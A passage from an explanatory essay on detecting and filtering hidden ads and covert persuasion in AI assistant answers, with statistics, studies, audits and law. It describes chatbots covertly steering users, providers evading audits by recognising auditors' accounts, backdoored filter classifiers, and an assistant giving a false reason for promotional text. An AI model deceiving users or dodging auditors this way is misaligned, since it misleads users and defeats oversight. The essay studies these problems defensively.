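Someone who asks for one such recommendation a week would need about eight years to collect 420 answers, and the assistant would change many times in those years. The tester also has to know the honest rate. If the only way to learn it is to collect answers from an honest assistant, the test needs about 860 answers from that assistant and another 860 from the one being tested.

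### A limit on every detector

A more general result covers every possible way to examine a single answer. Suppose a detector receives one answer, which comes from either an honest assistant or a biased one. Its recall is the share of the biased assistant's answers that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the same share for the honest one. For any detector:

recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

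TV is the total variation distance, which the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines as the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two sources of text. An event might be "the answer names Aster" or "the answer has more than 200 words". The distance is 0 if every answer is equally likely to come from either assistant and 1 if the two never give the same answer.

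*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) uses the first inequality to study how well a detector can separate AI writing from human writing, but the inequality holds for any two sources. The detector flagging an answer is an event, so the probability of a flag can't differ between the two assistants by more than the largest difference in probability for any event.

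The second inequality is a standard result called Pinsker's inequality. KL is an average over the biased assistant's answers. For each answer, it takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the biased assistant is to give it than the honest one. In the example, this is:

KL = 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.20) + 0.75 × ln(0.75 / 0.80) ≈ 0.0074

The square root of half this number is about 0.061, and the actual total variation distance is 0.05. The best detector flags every answer that names Aster, which catches 25% of the biased assistant's answers and wrongly flags 20% of the honest one's. A filter with a false-positive rate of 1% could catch at most 6% of the biased assistant's answers, however large its model.

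The same inequality explains why inserted ads are much easier to catch. An honest assistant almost never writes the sentence an advertiser has paid for, so answers with ads differ sharply from answers without them. The best detector tested by Heineking and colleagues had a recall of 0.998 on familiar ads and a false-positive rate of about 0.002, so the distance between the two kinds of answers in that test must have been at least 0.996.

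Small shifts in wording can also add up to something detectable. The KL of a whole answer is the sum of the average KL at each token. If bids affected each of 100 tokens as much as they affected the choice of Aster, the total would be about 0.74. The bound would then allow a detector's recall to be up to 61 percentage points above its false-positive rate, though real detectors may not reach that limit. A provider that tilts a whole essay toward its advertisers therefore takes a greater risk of detection than one that changes a single choice of brand.

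### Small effects on many people

The total variation distance also limits how much one answer can change what people do on average. If the distance is 0.05, the honest and biased assistants' answers can be paired so that they are identical 95% of the time. A user who gets the same answer from either assistant will make the same decision. Decisions can differ only in the other 5% of cases, so the bias can change the probability of any decision by at most 5 percentage points.

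In practice the change would be smaller, because most people don't buy what an assistant names. Suppose one in ten people who see Aster in an answer buys it, and nobody who doesn't see it there does. The bias then raises each person's chance of buying it by half a percentage point, which few people would notice. But if a million people ask, Aster gains 5,000 sales.

The table gives the same calculation for smaller shifts, along with the number of answers a tester who knows the honest rate would need.

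| Share of answers naming Aster (honest rate 20%) | Distance | Answers needed | Extra sales per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.05 | 420 | 5,000 |
| 22.5% | 0.025 | 1,600 | 2,500 |
| 21% | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Halving the shift halves the extra sales, but a filter then needs about four times as many answers to detect it. Chakraborty and colleagues derive the general result that the required number of samples grows as the inverse square of the distance. This favors a provider with many users, which can make up for a smaller shift by applying it to more people, while each person's filter still sees only a handful of answers.

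The limit applies to averages, so it doesn't rule out severe harm to a few people. An assistant that gives dangerous medical advice to one user in a thousand is only a distance of about 0.001 from an honest one. But a filter could detect the dangerous answer, because it differs from what an honest assistant would say.

### Detectors with limited time

The best possible detector compares how likely an honest assistant and a biased one would be to write the answer. A filter on a phone can't do this because the provider keeps its model private and the filter has no honest copy to compare it with. The filter has to rely on general patterns, so it may perform far worse than the best detector even when honest and biased answers differ greatly.

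Limited computing power can also make filtering impossible in a stronger sense. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for every language model, there is a second model of similar speed whose answers are harmful by some standard but cannot be told apart from the first model's answers by any efficient output filter. This is true even if the filter runs for longer than the model does.

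The proof assumes that there are time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but can't be solved without a long computation. Cryptographers have had a candidate since 1996, but nobody has proved that there is no faster way to solve it.

The theorem shows that for some models and standards of harm, no efficient filter works. It doesn't show that ordinary ads are hard to filter, because the researchers were free to choose both the model and the standard of harm, whereas an advertiser needs readers to recognise its product. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is trivial to build if it is easy to tell whether an answer is harmful. They also acknowledge that the model behind their main result, which concerns filtering users' prompts, may behave in contrived ways.

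One example of a difficult answer is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients to cut costs. A filter would have to work out the plan's consequences, not just recognise its wording.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Influence that is hard to detect may also be weak. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* with registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. They built a chatbot similar to commercial ones and gave people four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks.

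One of the three groups used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The covert arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale built from three questions, the covert effect was just large enough to distinguish from zero and about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

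The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home screen, and the share rose to 60% by the end, but the subject still came up in only about 3.4% of that group's conversations. When it did, the sentences that named it came to about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

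Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. The researchers estimated that the effect on people who received a covert argument was about twice the group average, but still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Timing may explain some of the rest, because they measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas a covert remark could be weeks old when they measured its effect. Among people who'd had an opening for a covert remark in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was about three times the overall figure, though the researchers warn against treating this comparison as causal.

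People with the covert chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they had used it about as much as the other groups during the study. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers.

The result is reassuring about occasional political remarks, but it is harder to apply to the vacuum cleaner. An assistant has to wait for a related subject to come up before making a political argument, whereas someone who asks what to buy has already raised the subject and is about to decide. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books while hiding its intent, 40.7% of participants chose one, about twice the rate expected by chance. Participants identified the promoted books with 9.5% accuracy.

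Both experiments also used promotion that appears in the text. The covert chatbot named basic income each time it argued about it, so a filter could in principle have found those sentences. Neither experiment measured the effect of leaving an option out.

The eight-week study may underestimate what a determined company could do. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and kept them restrained, and the participants knew they were in a study. But it may also overestimate the effect, because the researchers chose a subject on which few people have firm views and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. They expect weaker effects on more divisive issues, but note that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

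### Asking differently, or asking another assistant

The user can sometimes weaken a hidden preference by changing the question. *Just Ask for a Table* tested models whose instructions gently encouraged them to recommend a sponsored flight. With a short request to draw up a neutral comparison table first, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on average across ten models that anyone can download, and from 53.0% to zero across two older OpenAI models.

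A filter could add this request to shopping questions without having to detect anything. A table puts the prices side by side, which makes it awkward to recommend a flight that costs twice as much. It helps less when the options are about equally good, and it can't reveal a product that the assistant leaves out. The experiment tested only bias from written instructions. If a provider trained the preference into its model or changed the model's word probabilities, the table might show the same bias.

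Another option is to ask a second assistant the same question, which can help if only one provider has been paid. But models often make the same mistakes. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), in data from a large public comparison called HELM, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had more errors in common.

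*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found something similar when GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77 (1 would mean the errors rise and fall together perfectly), compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the three models' errors are about equally large, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% for three independent forecasters. If all three models learned from the same promotional web pages, a user who compares their answers might mistake agreement for confirmation.

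Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. SparkToro, a marketing research company, found that ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews repeated the same list of brands less than 1% of the time when asked the same question again, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*. If one assistant names Aster and another doesn't, the most likely explanation is ordinary variation. In the example, a biased assistant would name Aster and an independent honest one would not in 20% of cases (0.25 × 0.80), compared with 16% for two honest assistants. Asking a second assistant also sends the user's question to another company.

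### Pooling answers across users

One person's filter processes too few answers to test for a small bias, but the filters of 420 people could together run the test with one answer each. Each filter would report whether its answer named Aster, and a central service would count the reports. Nobody appears to have built such a system for AI assistants, though SponsorBlock users share the times of promotional passages in videos in a similar way.

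SparkToro's study gives some idea of whether pooling answers could work. *AI brand or product recommendations are extremely inconsistent* (Neerman, 2026) reports that the study used 600 volunteers and nearly 3,000 prompts. The lists of recommendations changed almost every time, but the share of answers that mentioned a brand, which is what a pool would measure, was steadier. The study left some questions open, including how many runs make such a figure reliable, according to Search Engine Land.

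A pool would have to protect its members' privacy, since a report that someone asked about a medicine may reveal an illness. One solution is an old survey method called randomised response. Each filter flips a virtual coin. On heads it reports the truth, and on tails it flips again and reports "yes" or "no" at random. No single report proves anything about its sender, but the pool can still estimate the rate from the total. This requires a larger sample. In the example, the share of "yes" reports would be 35% for the honest assistant and 37.5% for the biased one, and the test would need about 2,300 reports instead of 420.

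A pool that tracked many brands would also need a stricter test. With a 5% chance of a false alarm for each brand, a pool tracking 1,000 brands would wrongly flag about 50. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, it would need about 1,500 answers per brand.

Companies could also send false reports. If a competitor controlled 18 of the 420 filters and had them all report that the assistant had mentioned Aster, an honest assistant would reach the alarm level on average. Aster could protect itself by having filters it controlled leave its name out of their reports.

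Even an honest and well-protected pool of answers doesn't show how often an unbiased assistant would recommend a product. The pool could reveal a sudden jump in recommendations for one brand of vacuum cleaner, although the brand might just have released a better model. It could not reveal a bias that was there from the beginning.

### Outside audits

An outside auditor can ask the same questions thousands of times and compare the answers with a reference. In the Dutch audit, the reference was the voting guides, which match voters to parties by their stated positions. Few products have an equally neutral guide. The audit also couldn't establish a motive. International IDEA, an organisation that supports democracy, notes that the authority called the bias clear but not deliberate.

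If anyone can download a model, a service's answers can be compared with those of the original. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from commercial services with answers from the Llama models that Meta had released and that the services were supposed to be running. With an average of only 10 samples per prompt, its test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three quarters of the time. The test found that answers from 11 of 31 services differed from the original model's.

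The test detects any sufficiently large change to a model, and the 11 services may have had reasons other than selling influence. Providers also compress models to save money or add hidden marks that identify their output. Auditors can use the test to catch an altered model without seeing inside the service, but only if they have a copy of the original. Outsiders have no such copy of the models behind ChatGPT or Gemini.

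To avoid being caught, a dishonest provider might also use the altered model for only some requests, a case that *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers. If half of the answers came from the unaltered model, the average shift would be half as large, and the auditor would need about four times as many answers to detect it. A provider that recognised the auditor's accounts could send them only answers from the unaltered model.

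Velez and colleagues are more optimistic about audits of political persuasion. Covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so an auditor who repeats the same prompts over time could notice when the answers become more political. This works best if the change begins after the audits do. Auditors would also have more chances to catch a provider that steered users on many topics.

The missing reference for comparison is easier to get through legally required audits than through statistics. Europe's Digital Services Act now requires independent audits of ChatGPT, and an auditor with enough access could run the same model with and without its commercial instructions or advertisers' bids. Reports from users' filters could then confirm that the public gets the version the auditor tested.

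A local filter could use the findings of such an audit, but it couldn't remove the paid influence from the answers. If payment has raised Aster's share from 20% to 25%, one in five of the answers that name Aster do so because of the payment, and the filter can't tell which ones. It could add a note that this assistant recommends Aster more often than an honest one would, and perhaps list Birch and Cedar beside Aster.

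## Who would control the filter, and could AI providers shut it out?

A filter that lists Birch and Cedar beside Aster also influences what the user buys. Its maker chose those brands and decides what counts as an ad or manipulation. If the filter deletes text without leaving a mark, the user can't check those decisions. Someone who installs a filter therefore has to trust its maker, much as they had to trust the provider.

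### Bias in the filter itself

Small models absorb political bias from the text they train on. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) gave copies of the small model RoBERTa extra training on either left-leaning or right-leaning text, then trained them to recognise hate speech and misinformation. Overall accuracy changed little, but the mistakes differed. Left-leaning copies were better at recognising hate speech against minorities, and right-leaning copies were better when the targets were white people or men. Each group was also more likely to flag misinformation from the other side's media. A manipulation filter with a similar bias could have a good F1 score and still remove more of one party's arguments than the other's.

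Language models also tend to associate global brands with good qualities and local ones with bad, according to *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim, 2024). A detector built on such a model might accept praise for a famous brand as normal and flag the same praise for a small competitor. Nobody appears to have tested ad detectors for this bias.

A filter can also inherit a bias from a provider, because large commercial models often write or label the training examples. If a provider's model labels praise for the provider's own products as ordinary information, a filter trained on those labels will let it through.

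Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a stranger route, which they call subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any list that contained anything else and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

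The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins. A ModernBERT detector trained on ads that GPT-4 wrote is therefore unlikely to pick up GPT-4's hidden preferences this way. The risk is greater if a filter's maker trains a provider's small model on text from a closely related model.

The extension *AI AdBlocker (Experimental)* can run on Google's Gemini Nano. People who use it this way have to trust that Google hasn't biased the model toward its advertisers, though there is no evidence that it has.

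### Paid exceptions and open filters

A filter's maker may also let some ads through for money, as Eyeo does with Acceptable Ads. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *Legal Corner* (2025) explains that advertisers in the scheme must also disclose their annual turnover, and that users can switch the exceptions off.

On the web, anyone can see these exceptions because they are lines in a public list. In a language model, an exception could be spread across millions of numbers, so publishing the model would not make it readable the way EasyList is.

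A public model is easy to test, though. Suppose a detector catches 90% of ads for most companies but only 85% of ads for a company that has paid the detector's maker. A tester could take the same ads, swap the brand names and compare the results. By the usual statistical standards, about 700 ads per group would give a good chance of finding the difference. At an eighth of a second per answer, the speed estimated earlier for ModernBERT on a fast phone, checking all 1,400 would take about three minutes. Auditing a provider's assistant for a bias of the same size takes far longer, and the provider can limit how many questions the auditor asks.

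This kind of test can miss a deliberately hidden exception. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a classifier can build in a secret way to change its decisions. Ordinary tests can't reveal it, because the classifier behaves normally until someone makes a small, specific change to the input. In a filter, that change might be an odd choice of words known only to paying advertisers. Makers could reduce this risk by publishing the training data and code as well, so that others can train the filter themselves.

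A filter on a company's server is harder for advertisers to study, but the company could change what it blocks overnight. Some local filters have the same problem. Fastino's extension has to download its model separately, so the company may be able to replace the model without releasing a new version of the extension.

Users are safer if they can easily switch filters. Schneier (2025) argues in *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* that people should keep their personal data in a store they control, separate from the AI systems that use it, where they can see who has had access and withdraw permission. He is developing such a store at the company Inrupt. The same store could hold a user's blocking preferences and a record of everything the filter removed, so that another filter could use them.

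### What a provider could do

A provider could steer people to its own app, where browser extensions don't work. All the large providers have apps, but as of December 2026 their assistants also work in a browser. In March, Ad-Shield's *Can Adblockers Block Ads in ChatGPT and Other LLM Chat Apps?* (2026) reported that most ChatGPT use was in a browser. OpenAI and Perplexity have released their own browsers, and whoever makes a browser decides what extensions may do in it.

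Users can use the assistant's website in a browser they trust instead of its app. On Android phones, an app with special accessibility permissions can read another app's text and draw marks over it, though Google restricts who may use those permissions. iPhone users would have to copy each answer from the app into a filter by hand.

A provider could also forbid filtering in its terms of service. Google already says that ad blockers break YouTube's terms, but there is no public case of an AI provider acting against someone for filtering its answers. Under OpenAI's long-standing terms of use, users own the output but may not extract it automatically or use it to develop competing models. On a strict reading, these restrictions could cover a filter that reads every answer or one trained on ChatGPT's text.

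The provider could close the user's account without suing anyone, and the user would lose saved conversations and whatever the assistant had learned about them. That threat is stronger than a news site's refusal to show an article. It would matter less to people who kept their data in a separate store like Schneier's.

There are no reports that a large assistant has refused to answer people with ad blockers, and Adblock Plus was still hiding ChatGPT ads in August. OpenAI already gives fewer messages to people on the Free plan who turn ads off. Rather than refuse to answer, it could apply the same limit to anyone whose browser never displays an ad.

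An ad inside the answer arrives with the rest of the text, so the provider can't tell from its servers whether the user read it. A script on the page could check whether a filter had changed the text. To avoid detection, the filter could leave the page unchanged and show the cleaned answer in a browser extension's side panel, which the page's scripts can't inspect, although the original would remain visible beside it. The provider could respond by sending answers as pictures, but a filter could use text recognition, and blind people's screen readers would be unable to read the answers.

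The only response providers have already adopted is selling an ad-free plan. *Advertising Will Change AI*, an article by dfewer for the Canadian internet policy clinic CIPPIC, points out that people on ChatGPT's paid Go plan still see ads and can't turn them off, even in exchange for fewer messages. They would have to buy a more expensive plan or block the ads.

### What courts have decided about ad blockers

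Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in April 2018 that Adblock Plus did not break unfair competition law. The publisher Axel Springer had argued that Eyeo, which makes Adblock Plus, was deliberately obstructing its business. The court disagreed because users decide whether to block ads and Eyeo only supplies the tool, according to Morrison & Foerster's *Unfair Competition Law No Basis to Ban Ad Blocking and Whitelisting*. The court also allowed paid exceptions to the blocking, overturning a lower court in Cologne.

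The makers of AI filters could use the same argument, but part of the court's reasoning favors providers. The court noted that Adblock Plus did not get past any protection on Springer's websites, and that publishers were free to shut out people who used ad blockers. The maker of a filter designed to get past a provider's defenses would therefore have a weaker case.

Springer sued again in 2019, this time over copyright. When a browser opens a page, it turns the website's code into a temporary structure, which it uses to draw the page. An ad blocker changes that structure. Springer says the structure belongs to a protected computer program, so changing it without permission infringes copyright. A Hamburg appeal court rejected this argument in 2023 because the blocker affected only how the program ran, not the program itself.

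On July 31, 2025, the Federal Court of Justice overturned that decision and sent the case back, without ruling that ad blockers infringe copyright. According to The IPKat's *To block or not to block, that is the question* (2025), the judges found the Hamburg court's reasoning unclear and contradictory, because that court had also accepted that the blocker overwrote some of the website's commands. The Hamburg court had also not addressed Springer's argument that the browser runs on bytecode, an intermediate form of program code that copyright might protect.

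The Hamburg court does not appear to have ruled again yet. Eyeo says the court must also decide whether Springer owns the code, since much of it is open source or belongs to companies such as Google. Even if the court finds an infringement, Eyeo could argue that a publisher who puts a page online for everyone has consented to the copying needed to display it. FSFE fears that a victory for Springer could make ad blockers illegal in Germany and threaten other extensions that change web pages, including tools that block tracking.

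A filter that cuts or highlights text on ChatGPT's page changes the same kind of structure, so a ruling for Springer could affect it too. A filter that shows its own version in a side panel would be harder to challenge on these grounds because it leaves the provider's page unchanged.

FSFE also argues that websites need users' consent to check for ad blockers, because European privacy law requires permission to read information from a user's device. If courts agreed, providers in Europe would find it harder to detect filters.

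### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The closest dispute in the United States is over Perplexity's Comet browser, which has an assistant that can find and buy products on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal law against computer hacking and a similar California law. According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, one of Amazon's complaints was that visits by AI software forced it to filter out false ad views before charging advertisers.

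A district court ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the order on August 4. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon, so the appeals court found that the user, with the assistant's help, was the one who accessed Amazon's computers. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, and it refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

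A small local filter has an even stronger position because it sends no instructions to the provider's website and only reads text that has already reached the user's computer. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes an earlier case in which a court declined to apply the hacking law to a browser extension that passively collected data Meta had already sent to the user. A court could rule differently on a cloud service that logged in to ChatGPT for its customers and fetched their answers, because that service would communicate directly with OpenAI's servers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) draws this distinction for AI agents in general.

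The ruling is preliminary and leaves companies free to enforce their terms of service. For example, the data company hiQ won an appeal against LinkedIn under the same hacking law, but a lower court then found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray.

### Laws on hidden ads and manipulation

The US Federal Trade Commission's rule against ads that people can't recognise as ads applies in any format, so it should also cover a paid sentence in an assistant's answer. But someone has to notice the sentence and show that an advertiser paid for it, so dfewer wants enforcement that doesn't rely on users to discover the problem after the harm is done.

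European law is more specific. Since 2022, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned search results that don't disclose paid ads or payments for a higher ranking. The EU designated ChatGPT a search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act, but the designation still makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that ChatGPT's shopping answers aren't search results.

The Digital Services Act also requires very large search engines to keep a public archive of the ads they show and who paid for them. A filter could check the brands in an answer against that archive and tell the user which ones advertise, without guessing from the wording. A match would not show that the company paid for the mention in the answer.

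The EU's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. It applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A hidden ad for a decent vacuum cleaner probably wouldn't cause that much harm, but an assistant that talked people into ruinous investments might. According to the law's introduction, ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

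On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the law would forbid businesses to design or run online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, even if they cause no significant harm. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread violations.

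It isn't clear whether an assistant's answers would count as part of how a business runs its interface. The proposal's detailed rule on labelling paid promotion covers influencers, defined as businesses that use their popularity with an audience, and an assistant doesn't obviously fit that definition. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal would protect people well where AI agents are involved. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would not apply until a year after the law took effect.

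### Do the web's two premises hold for chat?

Storey and colleagues thought web users had the advantage because the law keeps ads recognisable and because users control their browsers. Both premises hold for the labelled cards that ChatGPT shows on its website, and ordinary ad blockers hide these cards.

The law still requires providers to disclose ads inside an answer, but a provider might interpret that loosely, for example by putting "This answer may contain paid recommendations" under every reply. Regulators might reject such a general notice, but until they did, it wouldn't show a filter which replies contained ads or where the ads were. If a provider broke the law and disclosed nothing, the filter would have no label to use.

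Disclosure rules also depend on payment or another commercial connection, so they don't help with a companion app that makes its user feel guilty for leaving, or with text that a website plants without paying the provider.

Users also have less control. They can filter answers on a computer with an independent browser, but mostly can't in a phone app. Spoken answers are the hardest to filter, because the filter would have to transcribe, check and replace the speech without an awkward pause. If the assistant buys the product itself, there may be no recommendation to filter. Even with full control of the screen, users can only change what the provider sends. That was usually enough on the web, because the article existed separately from its ads, but an assistant's provider also controls how the model writes the answer.

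### Paying for an assistant or running one at home

Users could avoid the contest by paying for an ad-free assistant or by having a local model write the whole answer. The table compares these options with a filter, using US prices.

| Option | Cost to the user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Local ad detector | About 150 MB of memory for ModernBERT; could be free | Works poorly in phone apps and can't see omissions |
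| ChatGPT Free with ads turned off | Fewer messages and possibly fewer tools | The provider can still favor its own interests |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 a month | The provider can still favor its own interests |
| Small local assistant | A computer with about 16 GB of memory | Knows less and makes more mistakes |
| Large local assistant | About $9,500 for a suitable computer in 2025 | Expensive and needs upkeep |

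Paying for Plus removes the ads that OpenAI sells, but promotional text can still appear. AdGuard's *ChatGPT might be getting ads soon* describes a subscriber on the $20 plan whose answer promoted a business service with a limited-time discount. When the subscriber asked whether this was an ad, ChatGPT replied that it had to include sponsored links to keep the service free. Other users thought ChatGPT had made up this explanation, which is plausible because models often give false reasons for what they write. A filter would have flagged the passage whether or not the explanation was true.

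At the time of that article, only about 4% of ChatGPT's users, or roughly 20 million people, had a subscription. Plus costs $20 a month, which is far too much for some people. In the sock puppet audit described earlier, lower-income accounts were also more likely to receive ads. A free filter would therefore be most useful to people who can't afford Plus, but many of them rely on a phone, where filters work worst.

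A local assistant gives the user the most control, because no provider can change how it answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which anyone has been able to download since August 2025, runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. It uses only part of its 21 billion parameters for each token, so a decent laptop can generate a 400-token answer in well under a minute.

Larger models need much more memory. DeepSeek-R1, a leading downloadable model from early 2025, has 671 billion parameters and takes up about 336 gigabytes even when each parameter is stored in half a byte. That year, Apple began selling a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory for about $9,500, the price of nearly 40 years of ChatGPT Plus.

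A local assistant can still be biased. Its developer may have trained it to prefer certain products, and it has to get current prices from the web, where it will find promotional pages and planted instructions. One compromise is to use a local assistant for private questions and an online one, with a filter, for questions that need more knowledge.

All these options leave users to protect themselves. dfewer would instead require providers to separate the model that writes answers from the advertising system, let independent auditors check the separation, and stop using personal profiles for ads unless the user agrees. Rules like these would also protect phone users who have never heard of a filter, if regulators enforced them.
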